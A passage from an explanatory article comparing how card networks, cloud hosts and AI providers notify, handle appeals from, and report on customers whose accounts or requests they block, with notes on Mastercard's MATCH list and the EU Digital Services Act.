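| Notice | Depends on the contract with the acquirer or processor | Google's standard terms generally allow 24 hours to correct a breach, with exceptions; Microsoft usually emails first | Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when it blocks a request; Daybreak users received an email after losing access |
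| Appeal | Usually to the company that closed the account | To the provider | Anthropic accepts appeals against bans; Daybreak offers some users another attempt |
| Published figures | No regular count of mistaken closures from Visa or Mastercard | Cloudflare counts domains it drops over CSAM | Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals |

Mastercard keeps a list, known as MATCH, of merchants whose accounts were closed by their acquirers, the banks that process their card payments, for reasons such as fraud or excessive refunds. The list makes it harder for a criminal to move to another bank, but also for a lawful merchant listed by mistake. A listing normally lasts five years, and a merchant who disputes it generally has to persuade the acquirer that made it.

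European law goes further for hosting. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to give customers reasons when they suspend a service over illegal content or a breach of the host's terms. The requirement doesn't cover deceptive commercial material sent in bulk, which includes much spam.

Customers also need a way to retrieve their data while they dispute a suspension. Railway's users would have been much better off if they could have downloaded their backups during the outage. Hosts could not offer this to everyone, since a CSAM seller must not get the images back, but they could allow it when nobody suspects the files themselves are illegal.
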